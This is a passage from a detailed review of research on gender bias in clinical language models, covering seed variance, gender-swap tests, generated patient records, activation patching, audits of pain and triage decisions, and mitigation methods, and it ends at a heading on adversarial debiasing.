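The 1,000 samples measure the uncertainty from the choice of test patients, but not the randomness from the training seed. *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers* (Amir, van de Meent and Wallace, 2021) measured the effect of the seed on MIMIC-III by training classifiers on a clinical BERT with 1,000 pairs of seeds.

They selected the classifiers whose overall AUROC on the validation data was within 0.01 of the best. A developer would consider these equally good, yet they differed widely in how well they worked for each group of patients. A developer could not simply pick the fairest seed, because in most tasks a classifier's fairness on the validation data did little or nothing to predict its fairness on the test data.

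Amir and colleagues then used the original code to repeat about half of the tasks in *Hurtful Words* (29 in their text, 28 in their table) with 100 seeds. They found an average of 3.0 significant recall gaps between men and women (standard deviation 1.2), of which 67.8 percent favoured men (standard deviation 25.2 points). The apparent direction of the gaps therefore depended heavily on the seed.

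They describe their counts as roughly half of the originals, as expected from half the tasks. That is true for specificity (9.5 against 20) and parity (11.2 against 25), but their 3.0 recall gaps are less than a quarter of the original 13. Chance alone would produce about 1.5 gaps in 29 tests. The repeated tasks were mostly those based on a single early note, so the original recall gaps may have been concentrated in the tasks that used all notes. If they were not, the original 13 came from an unusual run.

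Much of the variation comes from having few cases. When Amir and colleagues cut every group in the test set to the size of the smallest, results for the large groups became about as unstable as those for the small ones. Their test set had 2,752 men and 2,167 women, but only about 7 percent of patients had shock, or roughly 190 men and 150 women. With recall near 70 percent, the gap in recall between men and women would have to reach about 10 points to be statistically significant, even before accounting for variation between random seeds.

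The problem also occurs outside medicine. In tests on toxic comments, *Your fairness may vary* (2021) found that changing one model's random seed kept its balanced accuracy between 0.79 and 0.80 but moved its fairness gap between 0.11 and 0.30. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, warn that such variation makes group fairness measures unreliable for comparing models. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* reports fairness differences of up to 12.6 percent even between training runs with identical seeds, data and hardware.

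### Changing only the gender words

A recall gap between men and women can also reflect differences in their age, illnesses and what clinicians write about them. A gender-swap test removes those differences by comparing the classifier's outputs on two versions of the same note. The team changes "he" to "she" and "man" to "woman" and leaves everything else alone, so any difference in output must come from the gender words.

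van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, did this with 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III. They tested three models after fine-tuning each on the same MIMIC-III data. BioBERT and PubMedBERT had been pretrained on biomedical papers. CORe is BioBERT after further pretraining on clinical notes, case reports and Wikipedia articles, with a focus on patient outcomes. They made three versions of every note, describing the patient as female, male or transgender, and averaged the predicted risk of death in hospital.

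| Model | Female | Male | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 11.9% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| CORe | 23.9% | 24.5% | 22.9% |
| PubMedBERT | 33.5% | 33.3% | 32.6% |

Switching a patient from female to male changed the average predicted risk by at most 0.6 points. The choice of model had a much larger effect, with PubMedBERT's average nearly three times BioBERT's, although the two models ranked patients about equally well.

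The first two rows come closest in this literature to a before-and-after test of classifiers. With further pretraining that included notes, the male-female difference rose from 0.2 to 0.6 points, or from 1.7 to 2.5 percent of the predicted risk. This change towards men is small and comes from one training run per model, and CORe differs from BioBERT in more than its exposure to notes.

For diagnoses, the differences between the gender versions were about a tenth of those in the training data. For instance, the models only weakly reproduced the higher rate of chronic ischaemic heart disease in men. This would be expected if the classifiers relied mostly on the rest of the note. The diagnoses therefore did not show the strong amplification found in the pronoun scores, at least on average.

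Averages can hide changes in individual patients, because a rise for one can cancel out a fall for another. Another problem is that all three models predicted a lower risk of death when a note described the patient as transgender, after training on data with only seven such cases. Van Aken and colleagues suspect that those seven patients were young, in which case the lower prediction would be wrong for an older transgender patient.

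### Depression in 312 notes

Sogancioglu and Kaya (2022), in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, used MIMIC-III notes that two experts had labelled as showing either depression or none of 15 listed conditions. They trained classifiers on 360 notes, balanced by gender and label, and tested them on the other 312 and a copy of each with the gendered pronouns swapped. Swapping the pronouns changed the prediction for 10 to 30 of the 312 notes (3 to 10 percent), depending on the classifier.

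Their most useful experiment removed the gender words from the training notes but not from the test notes. The classifier could not learn a link between pronouns and depression from the training notes, so any effect of the pronouns had to come through the pretrained word representations. The table gives the lower of the two groups' miss rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates, and names the gender with the lower rate.

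| Word representations | Depression words closer to | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | male words | 0.62 (men) | 0.92 (men) |
| BioWordVec (biomedical papers) | male words | 0.72 (men) | 0.79 (men) |
| General BERT | female words | 0.76 (women) | 1.00 (equal) |
| Google News vectors | female words | 0.36 (women) | 0.88 (women) |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the classifier missed fewer cases of depression in the gender that the representations linked with it. This is direct evidence that a pretrained association can affect a clinical prediction. But the size of the effect depended strongly on the type of classifier, and Sogancioglu and Kaya found no strong correlation between the effect and the bias score. BioWordVec had the highest bias score, 0.09, but a smaller effect in the support vector machine than the Google News vectors, which scored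 0.04.

The test set is small, and the paper gives no uncertainty ranges for these ratios. The results also cannot show that ClinicalBERT's lean comes from hospital notes. The best-known version of that model builds on BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical papers, and BioWordVec leaned towards men after training on such papers alone.

### When the output should change

An output that changes with the patient's gender can be correct. BioBERT gave a lower probability of urinary tract disorders when the note described a man, which van Aken and colleagues consider medically plausible because of differences in anatomy. Suppose the odds of a condition are twice as high in women, and a man has an estimated 10 percent chance of it based on his note. Changing the patient in the note to a woman should raise the estimate to about 18 percent, if nothing else in the note already accounts for the difference.

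Whether a change in output is justified depends on the task. If the classifier is finding what a clinician has already written, such as a documented history of depression, the gender words should make no difference. If it is predicting something unknown, such as an infection before the lab results arrive, sex may be legitimate evidence. Clinicians should write down which outputs may change, in which direction and by roughly how much before the classifier is tested, because it is easy to find a medical reason for any result afterwards.

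van Aken and colleagues concede that their test cannot sort changes into right and wrong. A higher predicted risk may bring a patient useful tests, or it may lead doctors to overlook another diagnosis. They leave the decision to medical professionals.

The words used to signal gender can also distort the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* that tests signalling a group with a single cue, such as a name or a dialect, may not measure what researchers think they measure. In a clinical note, "M", "gentleman", "he" and "his wife" all signal a man, and a classifier may respond to one but not another. A team should swap these cues separately as well as together, and exclude notes that mention a hysterectomy or a prostate.

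A classifier can pass a swap test and still have a recall gap. Suppose clinicians record chest pain in men with heart attacks but often write "anxious" or "tired" for women with the same disease. A classifier that ignores every pronoun will still detect a larger share of the heart attacks in men.

### Does bias in a pretrained model predict bias in the task?

Researchers outside medicine have argued about this since about 2021. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) named the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that social biases a model acquires in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. The paper cites earlier work that found no reliable correlation between bias in older word representations and bias in applications.

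They tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning RoBERTa to predict a person's occupation, out of 28 options, from a dataset of more than 400,000 online biographies. They measured bias before fine-tuning with a pronoun score adapted from Kurita and colleagues, the same kind that Zhang and colleagues used. They measured bias after fine-tuning by comparing recall for people who use "she" and people who use "he". They then changed the model before fine-tuning by adding random noise, removing bias to various degrees or skipping pretraining.

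The recall gaps hardly changed, although the pronoun scores changed greatly. Surgeons whose biographies used "he" remained 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as surgeons whose biographies used "she". Even a model without pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

A regression linked the recall gaps to the fine-tuning data instead. A 10 percent increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in the ratio of women's recall to men's. A change of 0.3 in the pronoun score was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent. If that rate held for clinical notes, the shift of 0.866 for hypertension would change the recall ratio by about 1.4 percent, for example from 0.80 to 0.81. Rebalancing the biographies did not close the gaps either, so the counts of "he" and "she" are probably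 a proxy for subtler differences in how people write about men and women.

The experiment is less reassuring for hospitals for two reasons. Steed and colleagues removed the pronouns from the biographies, but clinical notes usually keep them, so any association between gender and disease can directly affect the prediction. They also trained the whole model on the task, which could overwrite earlier associations in a way that isn't possible when the model is frozen.

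Other results are mixed. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared 19 models and found that bias measures before and after adaptation to a task do not necessarily correlate. But *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested whether reducing bias first helps later tasks, and Steed and colleagues acknowledge that it can.

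Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) reply most directly in *Bias after Prompting*. They argue that earlier studies often used unrelated bias measures before and after adaptation, and that most covered fine-tuning of masked models. They used one measure throughout on four generative models, which they adapted by prompting, giving instructions or examples without further training. The task was to decide which of two people in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Across 40 occupations, gender bias with and without the task prompt correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

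Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so a strong correlation is less surprising after prompting than after fine-tuning. The correlation also describes the pattern of bias across occupations, not its size. In the largest Llama model, average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percent with a plain prompt, while the pattern stayed much the same. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. Their results table probably contains a copying error, because two different models have identical figures in all eight columns for plain prompting.

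In the more recent *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2-9B, a generative model. This reduced gender stereotypes about professions without harming the model's ability to recognise gender from names. Sharma and Le (2026), in *Encoding Without Influence*, also distinguish between representing a person's demographics and letting them affect the output. An AUROC of 0.92 for detecting gender in the frozen model is therefore not evidence of biased diagnoses.

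The findings conflict less than they appear to if the method of adaptation determines how much of the shift carries over. Full fine-tuning on many labelled examples can override earlier associations, while the depression experiment suggests that a frozen or prompted model keeps them. No study has yet tested this explanation on clinical notes, so a hospital should test its classifier even if the pronoun shift is small.

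### Testing a hospital's own classifier

To find out what the notes contributed, the team needs one set of classifiers built on the model before further pretraining and another built on it afterwards. Everything else should be identical, including the labelled examples, training method and seeds. A separate classifier that uses only age and severity scores would show how much of a gap exists without any text.

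The team then subtracts the recall gap before further pretraining from the gap afterwards. Suppose recall rises from 76 to 82 percent for men and from 68 to 71 percent for women. The gap grows from 8 to 11 points, although the classifier finds more of the cases in both groups. Someone who sees only the gap would reject a model that helps both groups, but overall recall alone would not show that men gained twice as much as women.

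Each comparison needs many seeds, which is practical when the language model is frozen because only the small classifier has to be retrained. The team should report the average gap and its spread across seeds rather than choose the seed with the smallest gap.

The hospital should also count the true cases before starting. If recall is near 70 percent, the test set needs about 1,300 true cases of each gender to detect a gap of 5 percentage points four times out of five. Few hospitals will have that many for a rare condition. They can pool several years of records or combine data with other hospitals. If they still have too few cases of a condition, they should report that the test could not reliably detect a gap of that size.

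## Test models that write or summarise notes

A generative model that drafts a note has to choose a pronoun for the patient, whereas a classifier only returns a risk score. If further pretraining makes male words more likely, as it did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the draft could call a woman "he". There is only indirect evidence that this happens in the generative models hospitals now use. Most studies test finished models, so they can show gender bias but not whether clinical notes caused it. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* compares models trained on different text, but its medical text comes from the literature rather than from clinical notes. Jiang and colleagues trained their Lang1 models on one hospital system's notes and broke down the results by sex, but they tested predictions, such as readmission, rather than generated text.

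### Invented patients

A simple test is to ask a model to invent many patients with the same disease, then count the women. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Zack and colleagues in which GPT-4 made 97 percent of its rheumatoid arthritis patients female. The real share is about 66 percent, according to a 1980 study from Minnesota.

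Ahsan and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo-7B-Instruct, a smaller model whose internal calculations can be inspected. They ran 10 prompts 100 times each for every condition. The model described 98 percent of sarcoidosis patients and 94 percent of multiple sclerosis patients as female, compared with about 64 and 76 percent of real US patients. The sampling temperature of 0.7 explains only part of the excess, because it would raise 76 percent to about 84 percent if a single word decided the gender.

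The more common gender is a reasonable choice for a single teaching case, but a set of cases that all make this choice can do harm, because students who see only women with rheumatoid arthritis may be slower to recognise it in a man. These results are for finished general models, so they don't show the effect of training on notes.

### Synthetic records

Researchers also use language models to generate whole patient records for teaching or for training other models without exposing real patients. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used seven open models to generate 1,000 records each for 20 diseases, or 140,000 in total. They compared the gender balance for each disease with US figures.

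Four models differed significantly from reality in 18 diseases, a fifth in 17, and the other two in 14 each. The only diseases in which no model differed were prostate cancer and preeclampsia, which each occur in only one sex, so four models were wrong about every disease that occurs in both. With 1,000 records, however, a difference of about 3 percentage points is statistically significant, so the size of the differences matters more than the number of diseases.

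The table gives the share of men among records that state a gender, recalculated from the published percentages. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Disease | Real patients | Qwen 1.8 | Qwen 14 | Llama 2 13 | Yi 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 81.1% | 57.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| Hypertension | 52.2% | 51.3% | 98.3% | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 51.0% | 33.4% | 98.9% | 94.5% | 93.0% |
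| Major depression | 36.7% | 26.4% | 0.6% | 8.7% | 54.5% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 25.9% | 18.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The larger models mostly assigned nearly all of a disease's records to the gender in which it is more common, even when the real majority was tiny. Huang and colleagues give detailed figures for 17 diseases, 16 of which are more common in one gender. For each of those 16, the largest Qwen model assigned at least 94 percent of the records to that gender. Huntington's, the remaining disease, affects men and women equally, but this model made 76 percent of the patients men. None of the 17 diseases has a share of women between 50 and 63 percent, so the results do not show whether the models would also assign nearly all records to women when the real female majority is small.

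The recalculation matters because Huang and colleagues calculated each gender's share of all records, including those with no stated gender. By their measure, the smaller Llama 2 model under-represented men with HIV by 13 percentage points. But 24 percent of its HIV records had no stated gender, and men made up 89 percent of the rest, 8 points above the real share.

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models write more complete records but are more biased, though they note that the trend is not statistically significant. Choosing a small model does not solve the problem. The smallest Qwen model is close to the real gender split for hypertension, but only 58 percent of the HIV patients in its records are men, compared with 81 percent in reality.

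The bias toward men for hypertension resembles the one Zhang and colleagues found after training on notes, but these are general models, so a hospital that finds the same bias in its own model cannot assume that its notes are the cause. Not every model has this bias, since Ahsan and colleagues list essential hypertension among the conditions for which OLMo writes too many women.

### Notes drafted from conversations

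Some hospitals use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Ahmed and Sadeque (2026) fine-tuned four open models for this task. They used 1,201 short, simulated conversations, each paired with a note. Many of the conversations do not reveal the patient's gender, because the doctor and patient call each other "you".

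When the patient's gender was unclear, all the fine-tuned models mostly wrote about a man. In a few other cases, they wrote about a woman when the reference note described a man. Ahmed and Sadeque then told the models to work out the patient's gender from the context and use the right pronouns, but saw no significant improvement, and such an instruction can't help when the conversation doesn't indicate the patient's gender.

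This is a realistic version of the pronoun test, but the paper mentions the result only in its limitations and gives no counts. Ahmed and Sadeque suspect that the bias came from the models' pretraining text. They did not test the models before fine-tuning or report how many of the training notes were about men, so the fine-tuning could also have caused it. They also say that some notes in the dataset use the wrong pronoun. One of the four models, Meditron-7B, is Llama 2 further pretrained on medical papers and guidelines, and it showed the same male default as the general models.

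The problem would barely affect standard quality scores. ROUGE, one of the measures Ahmed and Sadeque used, counts the words a draft shares with a reference note. The average note in the dataset has 48 words, so a draft with two wrong pronouns and no other error would still share 46 of them. The physician who rated the drafts gave the models average scores of 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for medical accuracy.

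A hospital can run a better test with little effort by collecting conversations that give no clue to the patient's gender and counting how many drafts use male, female and neutral words. With 200 conversations, the margin of error for the male share is at most 7 percentage points. Running the same conversations through the model before and after further pretraining on notes would show what the notes contributed. "The patient" is correct when the gender is unknown, so a rise in neutral wording is an improvement. The software could take the patient's gender from the record, but the team should still test what happens when that field is empty or conflicts with the conversation.

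Summaries need another kind of check, because a model can use the right pronouns and still leave out more problems for one gender than the other. The team can swap the gender words in a record and have the model summarise both versions. Clinicians who don't know which version each summary came from can then mark the diagnoses, symptoms and needs it includes. The model should summarise each version several times, because its output usually varies between runs.

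### Finding gender inside a model

Counting words in the output shows that a model leans one way, but not how the lean arises. Ahsan and colleagues looked for the place in OLMo's calculations where the patient's gender is decided. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a small network, called an MLP, that updates the list of numbers representing the token. The outputs of these networks are a kind of activation. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and watch what changes. To turn an invented woman with multiple sclerosis into a man, Ahsan and colleagues proceeded like this:

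1. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the MLP activations for the word "Male" in one layer.
2. They gave it a new prompt asking for a short description of a patient with multiple sclerosis.
3. When the model reached the last piece of the word "sclerosis", they replaced the MLP activations in the same layer with the saved ones.
4. They let the model finish and checked the patient's gender.

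To find the right place, they tried different layers and token positions and calculated a rewrite score for each:

rewrite score = (new probability of "Male" − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability).

If patching raises the probability of "Male" from 0.10 to 0.55, the score is 0.45 ÷ 0.90, or 0.5. A score of 1 means that "Male" has become certain. The average score across six conditions for which the model made too many patients women was highest when patching layer 18, near the middle of the model, at the last piece of the condition's name. For rheumatoid arthritis and sarcoidosis, patching an earlier piece gave a higher score, perhaps because the model had already identified the disease by then.

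Copying the activations at their original strength did not reverse the gender for multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis. When Ahsan and colleagues at least doubled that strength, every patient became a man. The text stayed about as fluent, judged by how well another language model could predict it. In one example, "Ms. Sarah Johnson", aged 42, became "Mr. John Smith", aged 45, with the same three diseases.

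Activations from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer worked just as well. Activations from "preeclampsia" had the opposite effect, raising the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8 to 96 percent without any strengthening. The "prostate" activations also worked outside medicine. In sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", they changed "she" to a male pronoun in 25 of 26 cases. OLMo therefore seems to use much the same representation of gender for diseases and jobs. If further pretraining altered such a representation, it could shift the pronouns for many conditions at once, which would fit the general male lean in the model of Zhang and colleagues. But that was a different kind of model, and Ahsan and colleagues did not study further pretraining.

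The researchers also tested whether the model's representation of gender affects its clinical judgement. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, all for women with anxiety and none mentioning depression. They replaced the gender words with "patient", patched in a male or female representation, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the female representation, averaged over four wordings of the question (with a spread of 2.2 points). Stating the gender in the prompt gave a similar gap of 3.6 points.

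Gender therefore affected the model's answers, but the size of the effect is less certain. All the summaries were originally about women, and some gender words may not have been removed, since the sample prompt in the paper's appendix still contains "woman". Other clues to the patients' gender could also have remained. A higher estimate for women may also be partly justified, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women.

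A hospital could patch its own model before and after further pretraining to see whether the notes had changed how strongly gender affects the answers. It would need access to the model's weights, so it could not do this with a commercial model available only over the internet.

### Nine models and three training sets

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* compared nine small generative models, each with 124 to 179 million parameters. The researchers trained three architectures (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) from scratch on each of three text collections. One was HC4, a new collection of biomedical papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines. The other two, SlimPajama and FineWeb, are general collections, which the researchers cut to HC4's size of 89 billion tokens.

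The test used 64 descriptions of patients in pain, adapted from medical exam questions. Each had a male, a female and a neutral version, ending in "He was prescribed", "She was prescribed" or "They were prescribed". The researchers compared the probabilities of nine opioids as the next word. The score is the number of opioids that were significantly more likely than in the neutral version, minus the number that were significantly less likely, so a score of 9 means that all nine were significantly more likely. Each cell in the table gives the score for women first and for men second.

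| Architecture | HC4 (medical literature) | SlimPajama | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −3 / 0 | 9 / 9 | −5 / −4 |
| Llama 3 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 0 | 7 / 6 |
| Mistral | 7 / 3 | 4 / 5 | 3 / 0 |

After training on medical literature (HC4), men scored higher in GPT-2 and Llama 3, but women scored higher in Mistral. Neither men nor women consistently scored higher after training on the general collections. A hospital therefore cannot use a result from one model to predict how a new model with a different architecture will treat men and women, even if the training text is identical.

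The scores count drugs but don't measure how much each probability changed, and the gender results include no estimate of how much they would vary with another training seed. The neutral version is also a doubtful baseline, because "They were prescribed" is an unusual way to write about one patient. This may be why the scores for both men and women are positive in most of the models. The gap between the genders is safer to interpret than either score alone. The researchers expect that larger models may be less sensitive to a patient's demographics, but they did not test this.

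They also ran BOLD, a general bias test in which a model completes Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses, and a classifier rates the tone. The models trained on HC4 showed no significant change in tone for either gender, yet gender did affect the probabilities they assigned to drugs. A model that passes a general bias test can still give different outputs for men and women in a clinical task.

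### Audits of pain management and triage

Two audits from late 2026 tested current models on clinical decisions, but only one tested for sex bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked 17 models, in 24 configurations, to rate patients' pain and decide on opioids. The cases were identical except for the patient's race and sex, which the prompt either stated or implied through a name. Young and Matthews had reason to look for a sex difference because in one emergency department, 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men with similar pain scores received an opioid.

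The study's main evidence comes from 50 cases written by a clinician. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Pain ratings were not consistently higher for either women or men. In the 50 cases, the results ruled out any difference of more than about a quarter of a point from the White man's pain rating, on a scale from 0 to 10.

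The opioid results are less certain. For 9 of 238 comparisons, Young and Matthews could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often the models offered an opioid. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered these cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, which left little room for a difference. The prompts were also short and clean, and the models had to answer in a fixed format. Long hospital notes contain many more clues to gender, and any differences clinicians have written into them.

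The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's sex. For the same White man, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6 percent of responses and another in 93 percent. Even two copies of one model, run at different numerical precision on different software, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended it. A hospital should therefore audit the exact configuration it will use, including the instructions in the prompt. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, told models to act as a male doctor, a female doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender. The diagnoses mostly stayed the same across these roles, but LLaMA-3.1-8B was consistent about whether the patient's gender was relevant in only 59 percent of 117 cases.

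Triage may be more sensitive to gender than pain management. Young and Matthews report that in their earlier audit of emergency triage, changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of decisions, depending on which of five proprietary models they tested. To interpret these rates, an auditor needs to know how often the decision changes when the same prompt is repeated. Young and Matthews cite a test of six clinical models in which 2.5 to 23.7 percent of repeats gave a different decision. The tasks differed, but ordinary instability could explain a rate of 9.9 percent, though probably not one of 43.8 percent.

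The pain audit included no specialised medical models. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) included them in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, but did not test the effect of patients' sex. They asked ten open models to assign an urgency level to children in an emergency department, then added one detail about race, language, insurance or circumstances and checked whether the level changed. They dropped one medical model because its answers varied too much between identical runs.

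The medical models were not reliably more consistent than the general ones. When the added detail was about race or language, the four remaining medical models kept the same urgency level in 28 to 89 percent of cases, and the four general models in 42 to 81 percent. The most consistent model was Qwen2.5-7B after the researchers fine-tuned it for triage, which kept the same level in 95 percent of cases, up from 81 percent before. It also responded more strongly to real danger signs, such as a seizure, so it was not just ignoring new information.

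This before-and-after comparison is encouraging, but the model was fine-tuned on a task, not further pretrained on notes. Most of the training examples were triage cases written by a language model and labelled with nurses' decisions. Aljohani and colleagues confirmed the result on 245 cases in the style of the triage handbook, but the training data also included 245 cases of that kind, so the two sets may overlap.

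The measured effect was partly a reaction to any extra line of text. Adding that the family spoke English changed the fine-tuned model's answer in 6.3 percent of cases, slightly more than adding that they needed an interpreter (5.4 percent). A hospital that adapts this design to test the effect of a patient's sex should compare "male" with "female" directly and include an irrelevant line as a control.

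## Reduce the bias in the notes, the training or the model

A team that finds a gender bias can edit the notes before training, change the training, or adjust the finished model and the classifiers built on it. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly on related problems. Of the experiments described here, only the one by Zhang and colleagues changed the further pretraining on hospital notes, and they do not report whether it undid the shift in pronoun predictions.

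### Deleting gendered words

The simplest edit is to delete the words that reveal a patient's gender. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, let a program choose those words from the MIMIC-III notes:

1. Rank all words by frequency, once in the notes about women and once in the notes about men.
2. Score each word by the difference between its two ranks, *r*₁ and *r*₂. The score is proportional to | *r*₁^(−1/3) − *r*₂^(−1/3) |^(3/4).
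3. Sort the words by score and delete them from the top until a chosen share of the total score is gone.
4. Train one classifier to predict gender from the edited notes and others to predict diagnoses. The edit has worked if the first gets much worse and the others don't.

The formula gives common words more weight. A word ranked 10th for one gender and 1,000th for the other scores 0.47, while one ranked 1,000th and 100,000th scores 0.15.

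Only 268 words accounted for the first 10 percent of the total score. Deleting them cut the gender classifier's Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, from above 0.9 to about 0.2. The performance of most diagnosis classifiers hardly changed. For six of the ten conditions, it dropped noticeably only after the deletions reached about 80 percent of the total score.

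Deleting a short list of obvious words did not remove every clue to a patient's gender. Minot and colleagues deleted 20 hand-picked words from a smaller collection of about 1,300 documents. BERT could no longer predict gender after one pass through the training data, but after ten passes it had learned to use other clues and its correlation was back at 0.88. A team should therefore train its gender classifier until it stops improving before concluding that the edit worked.

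Minot and colleagues edited the notes for classifiers, not for further pretraining. Further pretraining on notes edited this way would not expose a model to new pairings of "he" with a condition, but the model could keep the associations it started with.

### When removing sex harms care

The program deletes medical terms too. The highest-scoring words in MIMIC-III include Flomax, a drug used mainly for prostate problems, and "hypothyroidism", an underactive thyroid, which is more common in women. Deleting "hypothyroidism" removes the diagnosis from the notes of everyone who has it.

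Of the ten conditions, only urinary tract infection had a classifier that lost all its predictive power under the heaviest deletion, although that classifier was weak before deletion. Women made up 61 percent of the cases but 44 percent of the patients in the database, so the diagnosis was about twice as common in women as in men.

An invented example shows how withholding a patient's sex from a model could do harm. A hospital has 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar short notes, and 10 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women have an infection. A model given the patient's sex can estimate those two risks correctly. A model without it can at best estimate 15 percent for everyone. If doctors order a urine test when the estimate is above 18 percent, those using the first model will test all the women and find 200 infections, while those using the second will test nobody.

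### Swapping and neutralising pronouns

A smaller edit changes only the pronouns. Neutralising removes "he" and "she" or replaces them with "they". Augmentation keeps each original note and adds a copy with the pronouns swapped, so every diagnosis appears equally often with male and female pronouns in the classifier's training data.

Sogancioglu and Kaya tried both neutralising and augmentation in their depression experiment. With ClinicalBERT and a support vector machine, the ratio of the two genders' miss rates (1 means equal) was 0.81 on the original notes. Neutralising lowered it to the 0.62 reported earlier, because the classifier still had the pretrained model's associations. Augmentation brought the ratio to 0.97 with all four sets of word representations, including ClinicalBERT's, and F1 never fell by more than 0.01. Augmentation doubles the number of training notes, which adds little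 computation at this stage.

However, the test favoured augmentation because it used pronoun-swapped copies of notes to measure whether the classifier ignored pronouns, which is what augmentation trains it to do. Real notes about men and women also differ in other ways.

Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, found differences between boys' and girls' notes from a children's hospital in Cincinnati. Their classifiers for anxiety missed girls' cases more often than boys', by 9 percentage points on average. Neutralising names and pronouns in the training notes widened the gap by 0.8 points. Boys' notes were also about 500 words longer and more often came from specialised departments, and changing pronouns cannot correct these differences.

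Ive and colleagues then deleted the 20 percent of sentences with the least distinctive words. They report that this shrank the average gap by 27 percent. Among ten-year-olds, however, the gap grew from 8 to 14 points. Among five-year-olds it fell from 13 to 2 points, but mostly because the miss rate for boys rose from 24 to 34 percent, while the rate for girls fell only from 37 to 36. A team should check both groups' miss rates, because a gap can close when the better-served group does worse.

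Swapping gender can also create an impossible patient, which *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* calls a "phantom". A team should therefore not swap gender in notes about pregnancy, the prostate or other sex-specific matters.

Rewriting a note just before a generative model uses it requires no retraining. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested this approach by telling models to neutralise stigmatising wording in a note and then make a clinical decision. The instruction did not substantially reduce the wording's influence, and it was less effective than asking the models to reason step by step. The models had trouble recognising the wording that influenced them. The experiment did not concern gendered wording.

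### Rebalancing the notes

Rebalancing gives men and women equal weight in the training text. If 56 percent of the text is about men, a team can drop 21 percent of that text or weight the text about women by 1.27.

Rebalancing the notes as a whole should reduce a model's general preference for male words, but not the gap in log probability bias scores, because those scores already correct for the overall majority. Changing the gap requires rebalancing each condition separately. For HIV, 64.6 percent of matching patients are men, so an even split means giving women's notes about 1.8 times the weight of men's, which would also erase any real difference in prevalence. For hypertension, rebalancing would probably not remove much of the 0.84 gap, because the patient counts do not explain it.

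Rebalancing the data used to train classifiers has given mixed results. In *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) used MIMIC-III records to predict length of stay and unplanned returns to intensive care. Dropping men at random to equalize the numbers made both predictions worse for both genders. Adding artificial records of women improved predictions of unplanned returns for both genders. For length of stay, one method of creating those records made predictions worse and the other made no significant difference. Rebalancing has clearly failed if performance for women falls, because the harm from losing data or adding artificial data then outweighs the benefit of balance.

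### Neutral pronouns in medical abstracts

Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, edited the text before further pretraining, but they used published abstracts rather than clinical notes. They changed only pronouns that referred to people identified by occupation, and left patients' pronouns unchanged because sex can be medically relevant.

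MOBERT is a copy of BERT trained further on abstracts from 1965 to 1980 that had been edited to make some pronouns neutral. Llama 3.1, a large generative model, identified whom each pronoun referred to, and pronouns such as "his" were then changed to "their" where they referred to someone like "the surgeon". This changed 1,400 of the 379,000 abstracts. A second copy of BERT was trained on the original abstracts for comparison. In 50 test sentences with a hidden pronoun, MOBERT chose a neutral one 70 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the second copy and 40 percent for BERT before either round of training.

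Further pretraining on old medical text made BERT use far more gendered pronouns, and editing fewer than 1 percent of the abstracts reversed this. The effect was uneven. MOBERT chose a neutral pronoun in all ten sentences about physicians but in only three of the ten about nurses, who appeared less often in the edited abstracts. The test was small, and Schaefer and Roberts trained each model only once and did not test any clinical task.

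### Adversarial debiasing

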